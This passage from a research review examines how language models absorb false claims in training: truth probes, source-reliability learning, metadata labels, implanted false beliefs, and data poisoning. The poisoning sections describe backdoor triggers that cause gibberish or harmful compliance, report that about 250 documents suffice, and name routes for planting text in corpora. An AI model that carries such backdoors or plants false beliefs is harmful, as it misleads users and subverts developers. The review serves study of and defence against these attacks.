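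When a claim appears during training may matter, as well as how often it appears. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often a subject and its answer appeared together in each stretch of pretraining, and found that models kept forgetting facts as well as learning new ones. They learned the largest proportion of facts in the final stretch. *Layer of Truth* (2025) argues that false statements can displace what a model has already learned without dominating the data, as long as they recur often enough.

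A model that answers a direct question correctly may still rely on the false claim in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models trained on false documents sometimes stated a fact correctly but still favoured the false version when they had to use the fact in a card game. Further training on correct documents led the models to state the fact correctly again, but didn't correct the decisions that depended on it.

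### Reading truth from a model's activations

Even when false text influences a model's answers, the model may still register internally that the text is false. Researchers look for such a signal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A simple version averages the activations for a set of true statements (μ_T) and for a set of false ones (μ_F), and gives a new statement with activations h the score

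(μ_T − μ_F) · h

A higher score means that the statement looks more like the true examples.

These probes often work well. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it in 15 models on 200 statements that it had not been fitted to. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was between 0.94 and 1.00 depending on the model, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, the typical probe found just half of the positive cases. Using one to screen billions of documents would therefore mean either many missed cases or many false alarms.

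A probe can also fail on a kind of falsehood it was not fitted to. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were fitted to, and those fitted to one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. But a probe fitted to one form of lying scored 0.28 on those types, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them. There seems to be a general signal, but a probe fitted to a narrow set of examples may miss it.

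### Representing kinds of author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model can develop such a signal, even when nobody labels its training data as true or false, by learning to represent kinds of author. The US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars, for example, differ in their claims about vaccines, in style and in many other beliefs. By grouping authors who share such features, a model can learn a "truthful persona" and use it to predict what a similar author would say about a new subject.

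Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They used a probe on the model's activations while it read a TruthfulQA question, before it had answered. The probe predicted with up to about 70% accuracy whether the answer would be truthful, which suggests that the question's wording or assumptions had already pushed the model towards writing like one kind of author. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. Its rate of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%.

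The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come partly from Alpaca learning TruthfulQA's surface patterns. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the rate of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, so fine-tuning had some effect beyond TruthfulQA, but mainly in making answers less truthful.

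Their experiments with artificial data show more directly what the account requires. They trained a small model on equations, each labelled with its author's name. Every operation had a true and a false meaning, so one author might use a symbol for addition while another used it for subtraction. In one corpus, some authors were right about nearly everything and others were wrong about nearly everything. The model then gave true answers for a reliable author even on an operation for which it had never seen that author's work. In the other corpus, each author was right about a different set of operations. There the model gave false answers for the most reliable new author, because the known author with the most similar record was wrong about that operation.

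A reputation for accuracy can carry over to new subjects only if reliable authors resemble one another across subjects. On the web, a chemist who writes carefully about chemistry may be careless about politics. The features that reliable authors share may also be superficial, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features the model uses.

The small model also seemed to compute both answers before choosing between them. Whichever author it was imitating, probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for an unrelated calculation. If larger models work in the same way, fine-tuning for truthfulness might only need to change which answer they select, and they would still compute the false one.

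### How a truth signal can emerge without style

The experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues remove style and author names altogether and rely only on the tendency of false statements to occur together. They also show how much a model gains from the signal. If a fraction ρ of the examples are true, knowing which kind of example it is reading saves the model up to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second fact. This comes to 1 bit when half the examples are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. In their main experiment, with 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the signal appeared only after about 7,500.

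The mechanism is a comparison between the text and the model's memorised facts. When the model reads that the capital of France is Paris, "France" brings up the memorised answer and "Paris" enters the calculation with the opposite sign, so the two largely cancel out. If the text says Rome instead, they don't, and the leftover values are larger overall. The model then rescales all the values to a standard overall size, which amplifies the remaining values more when there was a match. As a result, it predicts the next memorised fact more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

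Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction associated with truth tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences.

The signal still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Telling true statements from false ones would not help a model predict a corpus that contained only true ones. No web corpus is close to free of falsehoods, but this result is a reason to doubt that removing them all from training data would produce the model best at recognising them.

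### Truth or agreement

Most probe experiments can't distinguish a signal that tracks truth from one that tracks agreement in the corpus, because they test facts such as national capitals, where the two coincide. There is some evidence that the signal reflects more than what people have believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a second probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from those they would have rejected, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. However, modern text mostly rejects those old beliefs, so a signal that followed the current majority would give the same result. The paper also cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

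*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on four families of models, using statements that looked less and less like pretraining text. It concluded that the separation between true and false statements depends on superficial resemblance to that text. Such a signal would be least useful for new events and unusual sources.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. They showed each model some claims that were obviously true or false, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Saved copies of the open model OLMo 3 from different points in pretraining switched back and forth between true answers and true-sounding ones, even while the training loss looked stable. In an arithmetic test where a tempting pattern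 led to the wrong answer, the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 82% within about 1% of the more than four trillion tokens they examined. Larger models followed such patterns less often, but they still switched on harder tasks.

Even a perfect score on the Mercury question would show only that a model can give the true answer when a false one seems more plausible. Most documents that discuss the length of Mercury's day probably get it right, so a model could still answer correctly by following the majority. Distinguishing truth from agreement requires a question on which most documents repeat the same false answer. In that case, Krestnikov's smallest models followed the majority, as did the truth signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial corpus. Larger models can also be affected. Slocum and colleagues found that truth probes often classified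 a false claim as true after they had fine-tuned a model on documents supporting it.

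## Whether models learn during training which sources to trust

Readers who have often found a newspaper to be right trust it more on matters they can't check. If a model did the same during training, pages from an accurate source would change its answers more than pages from an inaccurate one, and it could sometimes answer correctly even when most pages repeat a false claim. Curators could then help just by keeping a record of each page's source. The training loss doesn't require any of this, because it treats every page alike. A 2024 experiment nevertheless found a small effect of this kind, but a 2025 experiment with a much larger model found that the model absorbed false claims almost regardless of their apparent source.

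### Random tags that acquired a reputation

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave what they believe is the first clear demonstration that models can learn during training which sources to trust. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on facts about famous people, and replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some documents were definitions, which contained a random six-character tag, an alias and a real name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (queen). No document contained both a definition and a question, so the model had to connect the two across documents.

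The experiment had two stages of fine-tuning and a test:

1. The first stage contained questions and answers, along with definitions that had one of two tags. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers about that alias were true of the person named. If it had the unreliable tag, they never were. For example, a definition might equate "abc" with Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.
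2. The second stage contained only definitions, with the same two tags but new aliases and new people. Nothing in this text showed whether a definition was correct.
3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, without any tag, and counted the answers that were true of the person in the definition.

The model did better on aliases introduced with the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings, so it can only have learned the difference between them in the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training had taught the model how much to learn from each kind of document. The gap in performance was small, but it held over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model predicted them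 about equally well as text but used the ones tagged reliable more when answering questions.

This goes further than the example with two websites, where a site's name affected only the predictions that followed it. Here the source's record affected the answers even though the test questions had no tag.

However, "reliable" in this experiment means useful for predicting the rest of the training text. In a corpus where most pages repeat a misconception, a site that repeats it would therefore count as reliable, and a site that corrects it would count as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread material such as conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

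### Consistency, model size and an unexplained result

The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, it carried no information, and the model didn't distinguish between the tags. The model distinguished between them more as they became more consistent. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the reliable tag than on a true one with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on questions and answers that showed which definition was true.

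A good record can therefore hide a source's errors. In the simulated campaigns against copy detection, four sources could plant a false answer by being right about everything else. A model that learns from reputation might be vulnerable to the same strategy.

The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger models know more facts, which may explain the growth even if they are no better at judging sources. A model can notice that a definition is wrong only if it already knows, for example, that Socrates never lived in the UK. The effect also appeared in other language models, including Llama 2 7B, and in an image-recognition network. A tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version, so earlier training on ordinary text isn't strictly necessary.

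In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag and distrust the unreliable one, its performance with the new tag should have fallen between the two. But when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, although that doesn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the new one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, but they don't know why.

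### How a tag could change what a model learns

One explanation concerns gradients. For each document, training calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Suppose that g_D is the gradient for a definition and g_Q is the gradient for a question and answer about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition then changes the loss on the question by about

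−η (g_D · g_Q)

Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, but not if they are at right angles.

Training in the first stage favours aligning the gradients of definitions and answers for the reliable tag, where the two agree, but not for the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested definitions the model had not yet trained on and found closer alignment for those with the reliable tag. It is less clear why alignment develops. Theory suggests that training on small batches encourages it, and the effect weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when each step used all the data. But the models trained on larger batches also did worse on everything, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

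The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags slightly differently, then learn to draw mainly on the reliable ones when it answers a question. A probe gave this explanation limited support. In the standard format, where the tag comes first, the probe couldn't identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias. The model is therefore unlikely to recall the tag and use it to judge whether the definition is reliable, but it could still have learned to retrieve only reliable definitions. The two explanations are compatible, since gradient alignment could cause selective retrieval to develop.

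*Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, presents the same finding and also shows that models retain information about when they learned a fact. When a model was fine-tuned on several separate sets of facts in turn, its average activations for each set lay along a line in the exact order of training. Probes could tell early facts from late ones with about 90% accuracy, and further fine-tuning enabled models to report when they had learned a fact. Models can therefore retain information about a fact's origin that isn't stated in the text. The thesis suggests that this could help a model detect and resist changes to what it knows, but recent facts are not necessarily less accurate than old ones.

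### Web addresses as labels in pretraining

Metadata conditioning labels real pretraining text, usually by placing a web address before each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea partly to a 2024 experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with unrelated text that served as junk data. Adding a special token before the biographies helped the models memorise more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the models had learned to recognise a high-quality source, and that domain names such as wikipedia.org might have the same effect in a real corpus. But the token only marked text that was worth memorising. Because the junk was unrelated to the biographies, the models didn't have to choose between conflicting claims.

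Gao and colleagues tested a method named MeCo, which adds web addresses to training text. For the first 90% of pretraining, MeCo puts the site's domain name before each document and computes the loss only on the document's own words. The last 10% of the text has no domain names, so that the model learns to work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The team had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

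Later work found that the benefit depends on the kind of label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Full web addresses helped, while quality scores and broad topics did not. A model trained with addresses matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens, but the advantage appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data and a different evaluation system.

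Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. The original scores were whole numbers, and the data set had already dropped pages that scored below 3, which left only 3, 4 and 5. Models learned faster when the team used scores from 25 to 50. More detailed topic labels also helped.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine benchmarks (%) |
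|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, 25 to 50 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| The same five meaningless tokens | 47.1 |

Adding the finer quality score to the address gave no further gain by the end of training. The team says it has no clear explanation of why labels help.

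### Learning faster is different from judging better

These gains don't show that the models learned which sources to believe. The quality scores measure how educational a page is, as estimated by a classifier trained on another model's ratings. A clear, well-organised lesson can score highly and still contain an error.

Part of the benefit of web addresses comes from a shortcut. The end of an address often summarises the page, so a model can lower its loss by copying words from it. Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall in training loss to this copying, although the domain name also contributed to the benchmark scores.

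Gao and colleagues ran a more informative test by replacing every address with its own random string. The model still scored 56.7%, so it didn't need to know that a page came from Wikipedia. It could still have learned to judge sources, since Krasheninnikov's tags were also random strings and acquired their meaning during training. But short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, and "technology leader biography" gives no information about accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that labels may help them organise a mixed corpus without any knowledge of its quality. The topic result fits the second explanation better.

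Of the ten benchmarks used to evaluate MeCo, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing accuracy on disputed claims. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training the standard model on more text raised it to 37.8%. Even setting aside TruthfulQA's other problems, only the remaining 0.7 percentage points could be due to better judgement of sources.

Models trained with web addresses learn to associate each site with the kind of content it publishes. When a prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia website, Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% on a test of everyday knowledge. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, it scored 53.6%. Invented addresses that sounded suitable, such as factquizmaster.com, could also improve its scores, so a model may respond to how authoritative a name sounds as well as to a site's record.

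But most users ask questions without naming a site. When the last part of training omits site names, the prediction that minimises the loss is again the blended one, 0.7 in the two-website example. Any lasting preference for the better site would have to come from something like implicit meta-learning, which these studies didn't measure.

### Implanting a false claim in a larger model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that models use source information much during training. Its method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. Another model then plans, writes and revises documents of many types, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. A full set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 to generate.

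They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Class | Example of a false claim | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the end of its training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the end of its training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
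| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

To find out whether the models had only learned to repeat a claim, the team used three kinds of test. The first measured generality, meaning whether a model used the claim in other tasks. For example, the team trained a model on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, the models' answers were consistent with the false version. Training on more varied documents made this more likely, even when the total number of documents stayed the same.

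The second was robustness. Telling the model that it had recently trained on something false and should answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. Most implanted beliefs also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through an answer in at most 10% of cases. Beliefs in egregious claims were less robust.

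The third test examined internal representations. Ordinary truth probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and usually classified the fact it had replaced as false. The researchers then used a stricter method on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated the true claims from the false ones. This method identified most of the false claims, but it missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may still have represented the claim as true, because the probe may instead have detected that the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

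Models usually began to believe a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Less plausible claims required more documents. The best predictor of success was how likely the original model was to give the false answer to a multiple-choice question, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

### Credible names and explicit warnings

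The team then tested whether the apparent source mattered by having a model rewrite the documents in several ways, changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another used believable but invented ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation. All three implanted the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but that rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Belief did depend on whether the documents stated the claim directly and didn't contradict each other.

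Explicit warnings had little more effect. In one experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, a longer introduction also listed which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked about such a document, the model easily identified it as false. Either it didn't use this ability during training, or it did and learned the claim anyway.

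One kind of instruction that did work was a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers trained the model on conversations with this prompt, and when they removed it for the test, the model no longer held the false beliefs. Similar instructions placed before ordinary documents helped, but less reliably. Slocum and colleagues think that the model assigned the claims to a role it was playing, and so kept them apart from what it states in its normal voice. This resembles the idea that models represent different kinds of author. The model may also have had little need to store the facts, because it could predict the replies from the system prompt. But the longer warning also summarised the false claim, and it didn't protect the model.

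### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model treats two tags differently, which it can do while still absorbing claims from both. Definitions with the unreliable tag slightly lowered accuracy on questions about their aliases in the first stage, so the model had not learned to ignore them. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning could stop a model from believing a claim, a much harder standard for a label to meet.

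Another difference is that only the 2024 experiment gave the model evidence that the label predicted accuracy. Its training data included thousands of questions and answers showing that definitions with one tag were accurate and definitions with the other were not. In the warning experiment, all the documents about a claim had the same notice, and the fine-tuning text gave no examples in which heeding the notice led to better predictions.

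Two 2026 papers support the idea that labels need this kind of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* studied models trained to accept statements that appeared between a particular pair of tags. On its measure of how strongly a model registers falsity, false statements scored between 0.31 and 0.34 outside the tags, while the same statements scored no more than 0.01 inside them. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* fine-tuned models on questions where a cue marked the right option with a chosen probability and the target answer was always correct. It concludes that reliable cues can come to control a model's behaviour. Both papers concern labels that a model sees when it answers, so they don't show that a label would change what a model learns from a document.

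There is also evidence against this explanation. Models had presumably learned the reputations of well-known institutions during pretraining, yet attributing claims to those institutions made no difference. Models should also have learned what words such as "false" mean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags, which had worked in this setting, with "is" and "is not". These ordinary words were only partly effective as labels. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested with questions about the name behind an alias, but not when tested with questions about the person's life.

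The number of documents may matter more. In the 2024 experiment, each alias had one definition, which the model saw a few times, whereas a full set for an implanted claim had 40,000 documents. If documents' effects simply add up and a warning removed three quarters of each one's effect, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the same effect as 10,000 without, which is already enough to make a model state most plausible claims. Only egregious claims, which need more documents, would weaken noticeably. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern, and it could also explain why credible names made no difference. Repeating the label experiments with around 2,000 documents would test this well, because belief is only beginning to form at that point and even a modest effect should be visible.

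Plausibility helps explain which claims resisted, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself. The statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra contradicts nothing a model has learned. If labels mattered only for implausible claims, the tags should have had no effect on these definitions.

The main experiments in both studies used fine-tuning, so a difference between fine-tuning and pretraining can't explain their disagreement. But that difference affects what either result means for a real corpus. Half of Slocum and colleagues' training text supported a single claim, while a false claim in a pretraining corpus usually makes up a tiny share of the text, and other pages contradict it. Those contradictions could make source information more useful, because the model would have something to compare each claim with. But pretraining also uses large batches, and implicit meta-learning weakened as batches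 grew.

An experiment directly relevant to curation would pretrain a model on labelled sources that contradict each other, some with much better track records than others, and then ask it about the disputed claims without naming a source. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect that more capable models trained with source labels could learn to judge sources, but note that existing models trained this way are small proofs of concept without modern post-training. They also point out that training often doesn't present several documents together, let alone several on the same subject, so models have few chances to compare sources side by side.

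## False documents planted in training data

In the implanted-belief experiments, the researchers controlled all of a model's fine-tuning text. An outsider who wants to change a model has to get documents into its corpus, where they compete with the rest of the training text. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

Some poisoning installs a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt and causes behavior its developer never intended. Other poisoning teaches a false belief, which needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried both. One of their backdoors made models produce gibberish. The false beliefs they planted included preferences for one brand of printer over another and wrong answers to factual comparisons,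 such as whether Texas is larger than California.

Ordinary testing will usually miss a backdoor, because testers don't type the trigger. A false belief can show up without a trigger, but testers still have to think to ask about it.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus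 to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

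Other experiments gave the same result. The team continued the training of Pythia 6.9B with documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

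In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any text into the corpus, rather than the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

Planting false documents in training data may be easier than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that attackers can also get text into training data through public discussion areas on other people's websites. They also introduce HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted text would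 survive web crawling and later data cleaning. Curators could use such estimates to find which parts of their pipeline let the most planted text through.

### Why a trigger differs from a well-known fact

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the corpus, probably in large part because only those documents contain the trigger. Adding more clean text gives the model no evidence about what normally follows the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the planted pattern. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

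When a false claim is about a real subject, the corpus also contains pages that state the truth. As in the 70/30 example, the best prediction gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the pages. The table uses invented page counts to show how the share held by 250 planted pages changes when the corpus and the number of accurate pages both grow 20-fold.

| Subject of the 250 planted pages | Honest pages, smaller corpus | Probability of planted answer | Honest pages, larger corpus | Probability of planted answer |
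|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger that appears nowhere else | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure drug | 50 | 83% | 1,000 | 20% |
| The capital of France | 100,000 | 0.25% | 2,000,000 | 0.01% |

The result for gibberish therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model that Marseille is the capital of France. That number might be enough for a subject few people write about, and a larger corpus reduces that risk only if it also contains more honest writing on the subject.

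Experiments suggest that the share of false text in training data affects how often a model gives false answers. In *Layer of Truth*, researchers continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The models had already learned the facts, which may be why they still gave true answers more often than false ones when the text was evenly split. As the false share rose, false answers replaced correct ones, often abruptly after a long period without change, and the models didn't become more hesitant.

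Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which doesn't fit the table. However, the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts, so the common ones didn't have the extra support that a web corpus would give them.

Repeating a claim also has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Qwen3-8B was trained on 40 false facts. Its rate of belief rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents for most of their claims, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for false beliefs.

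### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Many medical subjects have little honest coverage, and errors in medicine can injure people. Alber and colleagues published a study of poisoned medical models in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

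Such a small amount of false text can still be a large part of the training data about a few treatments, as with the 300 false pages about one drug in the earlier example. Scores on a general benchmark will hardly change, because few if any of its questions concern those treatments.

The team also built a check that uses biomedical knowledge graphs as its trusted set. These graphs are databases of relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the unsafe responses, and about a fifth of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy, was 85.7%.

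But the check only screens a model's answers and leaves the false information in the model. It also works only for relationships that the graph covers, so it would be weakest on new treatments and rare diseases, where there are the fewest other documents to offset planted text. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that the underlying weakness is that models rely heavily on unverified training data.

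### Whether a false answer leads to a false decision

Most poisoning studies count an attack as successful if the model gives the false answer to a direct question. *Misinformation Without Triggers* also examines what the model does when it has to use the fact. The researchers trained two copies of each model on matching text. For certain countries, one copy's text gave the true capital and the other's gave a false one, such as Berlin for France. Comparing the copies separates the effect of the falsehood from the effect of extra training.

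The researchers then had the models play Guess the Capital. The board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from the training text. The researchers used a fixed rule to ask the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and to pick the city that best fit the answers. The model never saw the whole board, and its training text contained no games. Any difference between the cities picked for the two copies must therefore come from their answers.

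| Model | False capital chosen when asked directly | False card picked, true → false training | Correct card picked, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
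| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models in the study, those with false training chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, the rule picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with false training.

Part of this gap comes from the game's rule, which can correct any single wrong answer. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card usually needs three of those answers to win. But the gap was already large on individual questions. When asked directly, the smallest model always preferred the false capital, but it favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

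The style of the training text may also have contributed. The false statements used to train the smaller Qwen models followed just five sentence templates, so the models may have learned mainly how to complete those sentences. Slocum and colleagues used many types of document, and their models usually did carry a false claim over into other tasks.

Training on the false documents also led to more picks of cards that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false card rose by only 10.3 points, so a test that counted only those picks would miss more than half of the drop. When some of a model's answers fit Paris, the true capital, and others fit Berlin, the planted one, the best match for the whole set can be a third city.

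### Damage behind a correct answer

The smaller Qwen models were also trained on 465 true statements about each country. With 500 false ones added, they preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases, close to the false statements' share of 52%. With 1,000 added, they preferred it every time. A system that always picks the most probable answer would behave this way as the false version passes half of the text.

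At the lower dose, the models still gave the correct capital in 15 of 33 cases. A tester who asked for the capital would pass these facts, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model changed from the correct card to the false one, and 12 of 18 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. The corresponding changes between two copies with true training averaged three boards for the smallest model and one and a half for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

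For the facts that the smallest model still got right, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before training on falsehoods. Afterward, it was only about 1.2 times as probable. The direct test showed no change because the true capital still ranked first.

MMLU, a broad test with 14,042 questions, did not reveal the problem either. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower after training on false capitals, but a copy trained on true capitals lost nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the matched copy, the researchers could have blamed the falsehoods for a drop that came from the extra training.

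These experiments used very high doses of false text. At 1,000 statements per country, it made up about 35% of the training tokens for the smallest models. The experiments show how a planted belief can affect decisions, but not how often this happens in models trained on the web.

### The bushfire story that outlived its number

The same paper also tests real misinformation, at a much smaller dose. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales announced legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of its training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

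They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 included the false claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three from models trained on corrected posts and one from models trained on neutral text. Only two of the 12 prompts mentioned arson or deliberate lighting. The number of false answers varied widely between training runs, from two to eight out of 12.

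Only seven of the 15 answers that repeated the false story gave the figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a checker who searched for 183 would have missed eight of the false answers.

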